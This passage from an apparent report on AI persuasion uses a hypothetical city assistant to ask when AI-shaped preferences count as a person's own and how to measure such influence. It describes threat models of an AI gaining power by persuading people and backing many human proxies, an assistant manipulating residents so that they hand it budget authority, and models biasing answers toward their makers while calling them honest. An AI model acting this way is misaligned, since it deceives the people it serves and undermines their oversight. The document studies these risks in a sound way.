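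A system could also influence people through other people. If 1% of residents campaigned for the handover and each spoke to 20 different neighbours, they would reach a fifth of the city. People often trust someone they know, and the experiments compared AI only with strangers, so the neighbours might listen more readily than they would to a machine. But human helpers talk at human speed, and the AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it was limited to that speed. None of these studies measured influence that passes through other people, so any estimate of the potential gain is a guess.

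### Whether a slight advantage would be enough

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI seeking power would need to be only a little better than gifted human leaders. Using only human abilities, twentieth-century dictators gained enough control to have whole countries build weapons and infrastructure for them. An AI could help several ambitious people at once, drop those who failed and back those who made progress. Even if the dictators were mostly lucky, the paper argues, a patient AI could wait for a crisis, as Lenin did, and improve its odds by backing many people. If each of 100 proxies had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87%. The paper also suggests that an AI might begin by winning over the head of an AI company, whose products already reach a vast number of people.

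Some people have talked their way to great power, at least under certain conditions. History is weaker evidence of how much of their success came from persuasion, because we remember the few who won and forget the many equally persuasive people who failed. The 100 proxies would also not be independent, because many would be competing for the same office. An AI's lead over debaters in a short chat is weak evidence that it could do what those leaders did. In the 2026 experiments, the standard deviation among human persuaders in the same group was only about 0.7 points. If great leaders owe their power to a rare gift for persuasion, a 14-minute text conversation probably would not reveal it.

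The essay also describes the opposing view, which the author attributes to a friend, that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". People notice new tricks and push back, whereas a computer with a security flaw stays open to attack until someone fixes it. Rivals would have persuasive systems too. The council's supporters could use their own AI to answer the assistant, and the two might largely cancel out. There may also be a limit to how far anyone can move people. A commenter on the essay argues that evolution has honed human persuasion for a very long time, unlike mathematical ability, so machines may have less room to improve on it.

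The experiments give this view some support. Across the 2026 conditions, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling added about the same amount. Going from about 12 claims to 37 raised the AI's effect by 4.2 points. If the pattern continued, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims, or eight a minute for the whole conversation, which is more than most people could absorb. A far more capable system would have to find another way to become more persuasive. Newer models have not been much more persuasive so far. The most persuasive unmodified model in the 2025 project moved people by 11.8 points, and the models in the 2026 project averaged about 13. However, the issues and control groups differed, so this comparison is only weak evidence of a ceiling.

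There is less evidence that people adapt. Hackenburg and colleagues report that studies have not found that telling people a message came from an AI makes it less persuasive. Competition protects people only if both sides can reach them with comparable systems. The companies that build the strongest models could decide which positions those models will argue for. In the city, one assistant holds nearly all the conversations, and it is the party that stands to gain.

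A trial lasting several months could test much of this disagreement. Some people would talk regularly with an AI arguing for one side, while others would also talk with an equally capable AI arguing for the other, and anyone could stop at any time. If the first AI's effect kept growing even among people who also talked with its rival, and few people quit, that would support the view that a modest advantage is enough. That view would also gain support if otherwise ordinary candidates with an AI's help repeatedly won contested elections against opponents who had comparable help. The case for resistance and a ceiling would be stronger if the two AIs cancelled each other out, if people changed their views less in the tenth conversation than in the first, or if the effect stayed near 13 points as models became much more capable in other ways.

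## Choosing a standard for which preferences count as a person's own

Suppose measurement shows that the assistant caused 15 points of the 22-point rise in support. The city would know what changed those residents' minds, but not whether their new preference is their own.

Ruth is the resident who let the assistant renew her bus pass in January and allocate her neighbourhood money in September. In January she wanted the council to keep the budget, and she liked being someone who took part in local politics. By December she favoured the handover and thought of herself as someone who leaves such things to experts.

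Her January preference had causes too. Her mother took her to the polling station, her school taught that citizens should keep an eye on public money, and the newspaper she reads has backed the council for years. She chose none of this except perhaps the newspaper. If influence alone disqualified a preference, it would disqualify both of hers and those of everyone else in the city.

A standard therefore has to separate the causes that matter from those that do not. The city should also choose it before anyone sees the results, because people who dislike the handover will otherwise be tempted to pick whichever standard condemns it. Philosophers have proposed several, and they disagree about Ruth. (Courts have their own tests of undue influence, which matter later for consent.)

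### Whether she endorses it now

The simplest approach is to ask whether Ruth, as she is in December, stands behind what she wants. Its best-known version comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, finds several problems in the essay but credits it with widespread influence on ethics and the philosophy of mind.

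In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that succeeds in producing action, and a second-order volition is a wish that a particular desire be one's will. Frankfurt illustrates the difference between second-order desires and second-order volitions with a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it. The doctor has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to lead him to take the drug.

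An addict who takes the drug while wishing he would act on some other desire is moved by a will he does not want. Another addict is glad to be moved by the craving. Frankfurt uses the term "wanton" for someone who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

In December, Ruth wants to leave the budget to the assistant, though she still has a faint wish to keep a say in it. She wants the first desire to decide her vote, so by this standard the preference is her own. Her neighbour will vote the same way because he is worn out, but he wishes he still had the energy to care, so his preference does not meet the standard. This is a real difference between the two voters that their ballots would not show. The standard is also practical because an examiner can learn a good deal by asking people, without reconstructing their lives.

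The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just one more desire, so it is unclear why it should count as more the person's own than any other. Frankfurt later put more weight on being wholehearted. On this view, a person identifies with a desire if she is satisfied with it and has no interest in changing things. Ruth is satisfied in this way, but a year with the assistant may have caused that satisfaction.

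### When the system also shaped the endorsement

Her year might have gone like this:

| Month | What she wants for the budget | What she wants to want | Verdict of present endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Council control | To care about council control | Her own |
| June | Handover | To care about council control | Not her own |
| December | Handover | To be content with the handover | Her own |

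In June, easy delegation has changed what she wants, but she is uneasy about it, and the standard correctly detects the conflict. Between June and December, the assistant keeps telling her that she is someone who prefers to delegate. She comes to believe it and stops feeling uneasy. The standard then counts the preference as her own again, because the assistant has influenced her more. It therefore catches a system that changes what a person wants, but not one that also removes the person's unease.

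Asking about a third level, what she wants to want to want, doesn't help because the system could shape that too. The system could shape her preferences without planning to, because training that rewards it when users are content would also reward it for removing their unease.

Frankfurt accepted this consequence. In a 2002 reply to the philosopher John Martin Fischer, he held that someone whose whole character was given to her by a manipulator is still responsible for what she then does, since circumstances outside our control form all of us anyway. That is a defensible view of responsibility, and Ruth may well be answerable for her vote. But the city has to decide whether the assistant may rely on a preference the assistant itself produced. Frankfurt's original essay contains a hint of this problem. It says that someone can feel a lack of freedom on realising that her will matches her second-order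 volition only by luck and not through her own doing. Ruth could feel this only if she first realised that it was true of her.

One possible repair to the standard is to ask what Ruth would endorse if she were fully informed and thinking calmly. Carroll and colleagues trace this idea to the philosopher Roderick Firth's all-knowing "ideal observer", and they doubt that anyone can reach such a state. An examiner can still give Ruth better information, which would correct a mistaken belief about road repairs but would not by itself bring back her interest in who runs the city. If the ideal version of Ruth keeps her December values, she will probably approve of the handover even knowing all the facts. Restoring her January values instead would mean that somebody had already decided which values are really hers.

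The same difficulty appears in a recent attempt to write endorsement into the mathematics of alignment. Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on what a system may do to people while serving them, and one of these is reflective endorsement. They write τ for the whole path of a person's interaction with the system, θ_T for her preferences at the final time T, and D_refl(τ; θ_T) for her dissatisfaction when she looks back on the path from those final preferences. A system is admissible only if

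D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl,

where ε_refl is the amount of dissatisfaction that the designers will tolerate. Dissatisfaction is high if she would now prefer some readily available alternative to what happened.

To use invented numbers, Ruth's January self would have rated her dissatisfaction with the year at 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and her December self rates it at 1. With a tolerance of 2, the year passes because the constraint uses the December rating. A system that could not lower the 8 by treating Ruth differently could still meet the constraint by changing her preferences. Alice, whose assistant soothed her into eating badly, would pass too. In the notation of Carroll and colleagues, the constraint is close to scoring a whole episode by the person's final preferences, an objective they describe as "carte blanche" for influence.

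Kanwal and Tran mention two alternatives, requiring endorsement over a window of time or discounting later regret. A window helps only if it starts before the unease Ruth felt in June has gone. Their constraint of inner coherence, which limits conflict between a person's wants, goals, commitments and values, can also be met by changing the person's values. The assistant could end the conflict between Ruth's wish for fewer meetings and her belief in self-government either by respecting the belief or by weakening it.

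Reflective endorsement was meant to work alongside a separate constraint on how far and how fast a system may change people's preferences. That constraint could stop the assistant before Ruth came to hold the preferences she had in December. But it limits welcome and unwelcome changes alike, so it doesn't determine which changes are her own.

### How the preference came about

On historical accounts, whether a preference is a person's own depends on how it formed. John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) gives an influential account of this kind, on which a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Her ability to reflect on the desire must not have been impaired, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Christman later replaced resistance with alienation,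 so the test became whether the desire would feel foreign to her once she considered how it arose.

For Ruth, this means looking at the year's log. She would see that the assistant proposed nearly all of her forty delegations, kept the easy requests for itself and passed the hard ones to the council. She would also see where the phrase about leaving things to experts came from. The preference fails if this makes her furious, but passes if she shrugs it off as something every good salesman does.

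The shrug is harder to interpret because Ruth is reading the log in December, when the assistant may already have made her less ready to question it. Christman's condition about impaired reflection addresses this problem, which makes his account stronger than Frankfurt's. But the condition needs supplementing, because an examiner must now say what healthy reflection about an assistant looks like. Someone who trusts a reliable service isn't impaired just because she doesn't question it every morning.

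Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) does not rely on Ruth's verdict. In his best-known example, Ann is a devoted philosopher who came to her values through experience and reflection. Her colleague Beth is less devoted, so their dean has brainwashers give Beth the same values overnight. The next morning, the two women are alike in every respect relevant to present endorsement. Mele denies that Beth is autonomous with respect to her new values, because the process bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life and gave her values she cannot in practice get rid of.

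This gives a clear answer about Beth and a less clear one about Ruth. Unlike Beth, who was changed overnight, Ruth used her own capacities throughout. She noticed that things went well, drew conclusions and said yes, but the assistant had chosen the evidence she reasoned from. One could say that a secretly sorted sample bypasses her judgement, or that it merely misleads it, as a biased newspaper would. She may also be able to drop the preference after one long talk with her neighbour, in which case Mele's description of Beth does not fit her. Slow influence through ordinary reasoning falls between his two cases, and a persuasive assistant would mostly influence people this way.

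A more general problem for historical accounts is that other people shape everyone from the start. Ruth's ability to reflect came from her parents and teachers, who shaped her before she could agree to it. Kanwal and Tran describe a tradition going back to Aristotle in which the purpose of moral education is to shape desire through habit. They also note that democratic theorists think institutions ought to develop values such as tolerance and civic participation. A rule against all shaping without consent would prohibit schooling as well as the assistant's influence.

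Ammann considers a child who finds all violence atrocious. The child may grow into a pacifist, or into someone who wants a strong state with a monopoly on force because it keeps violence down. Either view could develop from the same early feeling, depending partly on the child's experiences and the ideas they encounter. If so, Ruth's adult preferences were not already settled when she was a child, and examiners cannot recover her true preferences by subtracting the influence of other people.

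Historical accounts can give a partial answer. A small child has few capacities for self-control that anyone could bypass, whereas Ruth's were fully developed when the assistant arrived. Education can also be judged by whether it leaves people able to revise what they were taught. A school that teaches children to read a budget and argue about it gives them the means to reject its other lessons, and an assistant that had done this for Ruth would have made its influence on her more likely to fail. Some education fails this test, such as an upbringing that trains children never to question an elder, and it seems right that it should. How much freedom to revise is enough is still a matter of judgement, and good parents disagree about it.

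### Wanting only what seems within reach

A preference can also change because the alternatives disappear, even when no one is trying to change it. In the fable behind Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. Without noticing, people stop wanting what they cannot have because wanting it is painful. He distinguishes this from character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to be content with what is available.

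Suppose Ruth tried three times in spring to ask a councillor about the budget. Each time, the city's app sent her to a form, and nobody replied. By summer she says she never much cared who ran the city. On Elster's view, her indifference is suspect if she stopped caring because influencing the council had come to seem impossible. A preference that changed through learning usually stays changed when the lost option returns, but one that changed because the option seemed out of reach, which Elster calls "sour grapes", may change back. An examiner who reads only the assistant's messages would miss this kind of influence, because no message persuaded Ruth to stop caring.

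Amartya Sen used the idea to argue against measuring people's welfare by how satisfied they are. He observed that people in long-standing deprivation often limit their desires to what looks feasible and take pleasure in small mercies. He cites a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which widowers complained of poor health far more often than widows, although the widows were worse off overall. Kanwal and Tran cite similar arguments from feminist and critical race scholarship about preferences concerning work, care and obedience. They add that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect structural harm. This applies to the city's January figures too, since some of the 60% who supported the council may have had little idea that a city could be run better.

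Martha Nussbaum's remedy, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), is to compare people's situations with a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be, including participating effectively in the political choices that govern their lives. She asks governments to secure this capability but leaves people free not to use it. In the city's case, Ruth could skip every budget meeting for the rest of her life without raising any concern. A lasting handover would remove her option to take part, and her contentment would not settle whether that was acceptable.

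Of the accounts here, only these give an outsider grounds to doubt that a happy person's preferences are her own when her message log shows nothing suspicious. But applying them can insult people. Someone who loses her sight and comes to care more for music than she ever cared for painting has adapted to what is possible, yet it would be absurd to tell her that the love of music isn't hers. Elster's exception for deliberate planning does not cover her if the change happened gradually, without her noticing. Nussbaum's list also needs its own defence, because residents who sincerely value efficiency above participation can ask why her list should outrank their judgement.

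### Whether she could have turned back

Ammann argues that people's values really change over a lifetime, and in a companion essay she asks which of these changes are legitimate. She borrows the word from political philosophy, where legitimacy concerns how an institution came by its power. She thinks judging whether the new value is good would be confusing, because the change alters the framework one would use to judge it. She proposes looking instead at how far the person determined the process themselves and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it.

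Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. A man suspects that he is missing something his friend hears in jazz, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he hears it too. A woman joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley, who had no view on jazz, watches one recommended video after another and is obsessed within weeks. Ammann considers the man's change largely legitimate and the woman's largely illegitimate, and she finds features of both in Finley's. Nobody forced the videos on Finley, but a company's commercial interests shaped the recommendations, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use.

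Ruth is closest to Finley. She could have stopped using the assistant on any day of the year, but she had no idea that she was heading anywhere, so being able to change course was worth little to her. It would have been worth more if the assistant had told her in June how many decisions she had handed over, and had made taking them back as easy as handing them over.

This account handles some of the trouble with upbringing, because it comes in degrees and does not require that a person's preferences began free of influence. It also gives designers something to build. But it rules out some changes that people might have good reason to want. For example, a recovering addict may choose a clinic because he cannot walk out on the third day. Ammann accepts this kind of limitation, since her standard would reject pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless doing so somehow respected each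 person's say. She regards self-determination as a starting point and says that parenting and education are among the cases that still need work.

### When the numbers are the same and the verdicts differ

Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that any formula could avoid these disputes by sorting good influence from bad using preferences alone. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if there is no single policy that the person would judge best in every cognitive state they could reach.

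Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist, and Diana, the tired woman on her couch, are both in such a situation. Each objects to the influence beforehand and welcomes it afterwards, and the numbers are the same in both cases. Suppose a system starts at random in one of the two cases and can see only the numbers. It can't tell the cases apart, so it can't get Diana off the couch without also being willing to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob should be left alone and Diana should be nudged, then no rule based only on the numbers is right in both cases.

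The city could contain such a pair. Omar was irritated in January when the assistant urged him to speak at council meetings, but by December he was glad it had. His ratings of that advice might match Ruth's ratings of each suggestion that she delegate. Many people would welcome the change in Omar but worry about the one in Ruth.

One can reply that a fuller description would tell the cases apart. Carroll and colleagues accept the logic but expect that capturing everything that matters will be very hard in practice. The reply is still useful to an examiner because it points to facts that a table of ratings leaves out. Diana may have signed up for a trainer, but Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. Omar's change left him better able to challenge the assistant, while Ruth's left her less able to.

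Requiring every version of the person to agree does not help much either. Carroll and colleagues consider a rule that lets a system act only if every reachable version would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. The rule protects Bob, but it also forbids nudging Diana, because the tired Diana objects. Kanwal and Tran expect that in real settings it would often recommend doing nothing.

### The opposite error

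A cautious city might hold everyone to their January preferences and treat any later change as suspect. This would protect Ruth from the assistant but lock in the effects of whatever shaped her before. If Bob were already a believer when the system began, serving his initial preferences would mean feeding him conspiracy theories indefinitely. If he somehow returned to his natural state, the system's best policy would be to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. An assistant guarding Ruth's January loyalty to the council might similarly keep her from seeing records of how slowly the council mends roads.

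Serving someone's initial preferences can change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man named Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. He does nothing to pursue it. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into a poet's life. He then comes to dislike that life, but the assistant will keep him in it because his original self wanted it.

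There may be few settled preferences about the budget to freeze. Ammann points out that people have limited minds and are not born with a view on everything they will meet. They can form an attitude to something truly new only by changing. Many of the answers behind January's 40% and 60% were therefore probably first guesses.

Ammann also argues that blocking legitimate change can wrong people, since the freedom to shape one's own life includes the freedom to come to care about new things. Such change could be blocked without any ban. For example, if an assistant recommends hobbies based only on what someone already likes, that person may never find one that would have surprised them. John Stuart Mill defended freedom of speech partly because people have often been wrong about what is right, and Ammann extends this argument to values.

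### A standard the city could use

No single account gives believable verdicts on all of Ruth, Beth, Omar and the woman who lost her sight. But the accounts fail on different cases, so an examiner can treat each account as a separate question and keep the answers separate. Evidence can partly answer each question, but each also involves a choice that evidence cannot settle.

| Question | What evidence can show | What remains a value judgement |
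|---|---|---|
| Does she endorse the preference now, knowing the relevant facts? | Her answer, and whether it is stable | How much reflection is enough |
| Did the system also shape the values or self-image she judges it by? | Where those came from and when they changed | How far this reduces the weight of her endorsement |
| Would she object to how the preference arose? | Her reaction to the record | Whether her earlier or her later attitude decides |
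| Did the influence work through her judgement or around it? | What she saw, what the system withheld, and who selected it | When selection becomes bypassing |
| Could she have noticed the change and reversed it? | Notices, ways to undo, and whether people used them | How easy reversal must be |
| Did she stop wanting an alternative because it seemed closed? | Whether it was closed, and by whom | Which alternatives everyone should have |
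| Would the same rule have blocked changes like Omar's? | How the rule treats comparable cases | Which of those changes are worth protecting |

The city needs a rule for turning the answers to these questions into a verdict. A reasonable rule treats informed endorsement as necessary but not sufficient. Ruth's preference would count as engineered if the assistant's steering explains why she holds it and that steering depended on her not knowing about it, bypassed her judgement, left her no practical way to reverse the change, or closed off the alternative. Her endorsement could not excuse any of these if the assistant had also shaped the values behind that endorsement. If none of these conditions applies and she endorses the preference, it counts as endorsed, however much the assistant contributed. The last question in the table tests the rule itself, since a version that would also classify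 Omar's change as engineered is too strict.

On the facts so far, the sorting of easy and hard requests would probably count against the assistant, because it worked only while Ruth believed her experience was a fair sample. That verdict would still require evidence that the sorting explains her change of mind. It also depends on the choices in the right-hand column, and two careful examiners who agreed about every message in the log could still disagree about those choices. The city would do better to have residents or their representatives make them in public, before the investigators report and without the assistant drafting the options.

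## Measuring how far and in which direction preferences moved

Even with a standard in place, the city does not know how much of the 22-point rise in support came from the assistant. Some of it could have come from a bad year for the council or from news about AI systems elsewhere. To separate these causes, investigators need to observe similar people who lived through the same year without the assistant.

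### A random holdout group

Suppose the city prepared for this before launch. In January, a polling firm with no ties to the assistant's maker asked 2,000 residents about the budget. It then randomly assigned 1,000 of them to a holdout group, which would use the council's website and phone line instead of the assistant for a year. The other 1,000 got the assistant along with the rest of the city. In December, the firm asked both groups the same questions again.

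| Group | Support in January | Support in December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 40% | 62% | +22 points |
| Holdout group | 40% | 49% | +9 points |

The year's other events affected both groups, so the 9-point rise in the holdout group is an estimate of how much the users would have changed anyway. The city attributes the remaining 13 points to the assistant.

A different random draw would have given a slightly different result. The standard error of the difference is √(0.62 × 0.38/1,000 + 0.49 × 0.51/1,000), or about 2.2 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 4 points, so the effect probably lies between 9 and 17 points. With only 100 people in each group, the margin would be about 14 points, and the city could not rule out that the assistant had no effect. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 4,700 people in each group.

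The holdout group's 49% also has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the city can be confident that the assistant raised support, but not that the handover would have lost without the assistant.

The comparison would be much weaker evidence if residents had chosen whether to use the assistant. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week study of chatbot use by Fang and colleagues in which the conditions that researchers assigned had no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but their heavier use may not have been the cause. In the city, residents who were already fed up with the council might turn to the assistant more often. If we compared heavy and light users, we would then attribute to the assistant a difference that existed before it arrived.

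A single question about the handover would not show whether residents had changed what they want or only what they believe. The firm should also ask how long residents think a road repair takes, how much they care about being able to replace whoever runs the budget, and how they would vote if both options were equally competent. It should publish its questions and planned analysis in January, so that nobody can choose the most convenient comparison in December.

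People also drop out of long studies, which *Long-term Measurements* (2026) lists among the main weaknesses of randomised trials that follow people over time. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 users stop answering, and 62% of the remaining 850 support the handover. True support among all 1,000 users is about 53% if the missing users all oppose it and about 68% if they all favour it. Even if everyone in the holdout group still answers, the effect could be anywhere from 4 to 19 points before allowing for chance.

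### What to compare the users with

Comparing residents with the holdout group shows the effect of having the assistant rather than going without it. Comparisons with other baselines measure different things, and the same 62% can look alarming or ordinary depending on the baseline. The table adds invented results for three more groups in the city.

| Baseline | Support in December | Users' excess | What the excess measures |
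|---|---|---|---|
| Users' own answers in January | 40% | 22 points | Everything that happened during the year |
| No assistant | 49% | 13 points | The effect of having the assistant |
| An assistant that picks accurate stories at random | 51% | 11 points | The effect of how the assistant selects what to say |
| A human clerk who answers the same requests | 54% | 8 points | What the assistant adds to ordinary human help |
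| Residents who deliberate with balanced information | 45% | 17 points | The distance from a considered public view |

In their 2022 paper on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues call initial preferences a "very crude" baseline, because people routinely change without any system's influence. Ideally, they would compare users with people who could see all the available content, had the capacity to process it and fully controlled how their preferences developed. Nobody can observe such people, so they instead use a recommender that picks items at random, and call the changes under it natural preference shifts.

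Choosing material at random removes the system's influence over the selection but keeps any slant in the material. If local reporters write mostly about the council's failures, an assistant that picks their stories at random will mostly report failures too.

The researchers wanted to predict a recommender's influence before anyone deployed it, using only records of what earlier recommenders had shown people and what those people chose. Their method has four steps:

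1. Assume a rule that links preferences to choices. In their rule, people are more likely to choose an item the better it suits their current preferences.
2. Train a neural network to estimate each person's preferences from the record so far, and check the estimates by how well they predict the next choice.
3. Let the new recommender show items to a simulated person, draw a choice, update the estimated preferences and repeat.
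4. Do the same with the random recommender and compare the two courses.

They measure the distance between the courses as

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ(system) − xₜ · uₜ(baseline)],

where xₜ is the item that the person chooses at step t under the system, uₜ(system) is the preferences they have developed under it, and uₜ(baseline) is the preferences they would have had under the baseline. Each product is the value of the item to someone with those preferences. Bob, who learned to love conspiracy theories, values a further exposure at 100 but would have valued it at −100 if the system had left him alone, so each such exposure adds 200 to the distance.

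In the paper's simulations, the penalised systems earned credit during training for content that would also have suited people's initial and natural preferences. A score based on current preferences alone would miss that fit.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
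| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon system has the best result in the first column, but its content would have had slightly negative value for the same people if their preferences had developed under the random recommender. Carroll and colleagues say the penalty reduced engagement slightly, but for the long-horizon system the loss was about 30%, which a company would notice.

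These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which nobody has for real people. When the researchers used their learned model for both training and evaluation, the penalised system still ranked above the unpenalised one, but the model estimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17, when the true sum was 3.36. The method may therefore be better for comparing two systems than for measuring how harmful one of them is. It also depends on an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices, and different preferences can produce the same choices.

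A comparison with a human adviser suits cases where people would have sought help anyway. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI system used in education with a human tutor. This comparison does not count any influence that the human would also have had. If the human were a clerk who disliked the councillors, for example, an assistant biased against them would look more neutral than it was.

### An influence budget

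Once the city has chosen a baseline, it can limit how far the assistant may move people from it. Kanwal and Tran define the preference divergence at time t as

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]).

Here θₜ is people's preferences at time t, π is the system's policy, π₀ is the baseline policy, E is the expected value under each policy, and d is a measure of distance. The system must satisfy two limits:

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t.

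B is the influence budget for the whole period, and δ_max is the cap at each step. In the city, d could be the difference in support between users and the holdout group.

If the difference grows evenly over twelve months to 13 points, the monthly differences add up to 84.5. If the assistant instead had no influence until December and then produced all 13 points that month, the total would be 13. The slow change would exceed a budget of 50 and the late one would not, although both produce the same result on the day of the vote.

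Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the difference at any one time. A cap of 15 points would allow the difference to jump from 0 to 13 in a month. To limit speed, the city would need to cap how much the difference grows each month.

The formula also compares averages, so opposite changes can cancel out. If the assistant made half the residents much keener on the handover and the other half less keen by the same amount, Δ could be zero. The city would have to compare the full distribution of opinion in each group to detect this. Because a distance has no direction, moving residents 13 points towards the council would use as much of the budget as moving them 13 points towards the assistant. Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline open, and say that these choices involve value judgements as well as facts.

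### Using public deliberation as a standard

A holdout group that hasn't been told about the budget is a good baseline for measuring an effect, but a poor guide to what residents would want after thinking it through. A deliberative poll is a better guide. The organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s.

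*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used the results of such polls to judge chatbots. The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on taxes and benefits, voting, climate and energy, and the design of chatbots. They recorded the views of 4,088 Americans, each on one group of proposals, before and after each person talked with one of six models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek's V3.1. They did not instruct the models to persuade, and told them only not to reveal their name or maker.

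A randomly chosen quarter of the participants talked about travel instead. This group mattered because six of the twelve topics concerned chatbots, and simply using one might change people's views about them. The researchers told the models in this group to discuss only travel, in case participants brought up the proposals they had just read about.

The other conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people in them said their views had changed. The average change on a proposal tended to go in the same direction as the change after deliberation. This association was statistically significant for the proposals on American politics (p = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (p = 0.01), where p is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if none existed. The travel group showed no such association (p = 0.46 and 0.26), which suggests that the content of the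 conversations was responsible.

Unlike the deliberative polls, the chatbot conversations did not reduce polarisation. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of people's answers rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The rise did not differ significantly from the rise in the travel group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it. The distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and barely changed with the chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than a fellow citizen with opposing views to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

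Hewitt and colleagues warn that even if a chatbot's effects match those of a deliberative poll, it may not have changed people's minds by the same process. They also advise developers against training models to match the polls. A chatbot might do better than deliberation on some questions, for instance by supplying a fact missing from the briefing material. Experts choose that material, and any selection involves some bias. The polls also become outdated quickly, and the researchers left out immigration and other subjects on which the relevant information had changed.

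A correlation across proposals can also hide the kind of influence that concerns the city. It would stay the same if the chatbot moved people twice as far on every proposal, or if it raised every answer by the same amount. A system could match the polls on 64 proposals and strongly shift people in its own favour on the one that gave it power, and the correlation might hardly change. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining large differences one by one, and say that differences benefiting the model's maker may be especially concerning.

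### Whether the shift follows the system's interest

For the direction test, researchers sort the survey questions into two sets before anyone uses the assistant. The first set covers outcomes from which the assistant would gain, such as authority over the budget, longer storage of residents' conversations or the closure of the council's phone line. The second covers matters where it has nothing to gain, such as library hours or tree planting. What counts as a gain depends on the system's influence incentive, so an assistant trained on ratings needs a different list. Suppose that at the end of the year, users' answers to the first set are 13 points closer to the assistant's interest than the holdout group's, while answers to the second set differ by only a point or two in no consistent direction. A general shift in opinion across the city would not explain that pattern.

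The shift could still have an innocent explanation, because all the questions with a stake concern AI systems, and residents may have learned what such systems can do after a year with a good assistant. To rule this out, the examiner can keep the question the same and change only who gains from the answer.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) ran this stake-swap test on language models in *Value Leakage*. In one version, a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. The correct answer does not depend on which company the user names, but Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its maker, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias on this question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. In another version, the user asks how many spots all living giraffes have in total and mentions a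 bet that will send money to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 was given a threshold of 40 million, with the good cause winning if the estimate was lower. It lowered its estimate in stages from 54 million to 36 million, while the summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the answer as honest.

The effects were often small. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tasks by trying them on Claude models first, so the results don't rank companies fairly. They also point out that a model may show no bias either because it keeps its values out of its answers or because it has no preference between the outcomes. An assistant that shows no bias when two charities are swapped could still show bias when the swap involves its own authority.

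The same logic works without changing a question if several systems discuss each other's interests. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Every model should treat a minor story mildly, so the paper tested whether models treated stories about their own maker more kindly than other companies' models did. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI did, but the paper found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean that a model was always favourable to its maker and never to anyone else, xAI scored 0.15.

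Many of the replies sound reasonable individually, and the bias appears only when a reader compares many of them. For example, when one prompt asked whether an allegation of improper data harvesting was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, a DeepSeek model answered that a competitor's unproven claim was not enough. Finke and Casper could not tell whether the companies had intended the bias.

Both studies examined what models write and did not measure whether readers' preferences changed. The city could test this with a trial that randomly assigns each resident to one of two equally capable assistants, A and B, and randomly chooses which one the ballot proposal names.

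| Residents | Proposal names A | Proposal names B |
|---|---|---|
| Users of A | 63% in favour | 54% in favour |
| Users of B | 54% in favour | 61% in favour |

On average, 62% of residents support handing the budget to the assistant they use, and 54% support handing it to the other one. If support is 49% among residents who use neither, then 5 points of the 13-point difference between 62% and 49% come from using any assistant, and the other 8 depend on whether the budget would go to the resident's own assistant.

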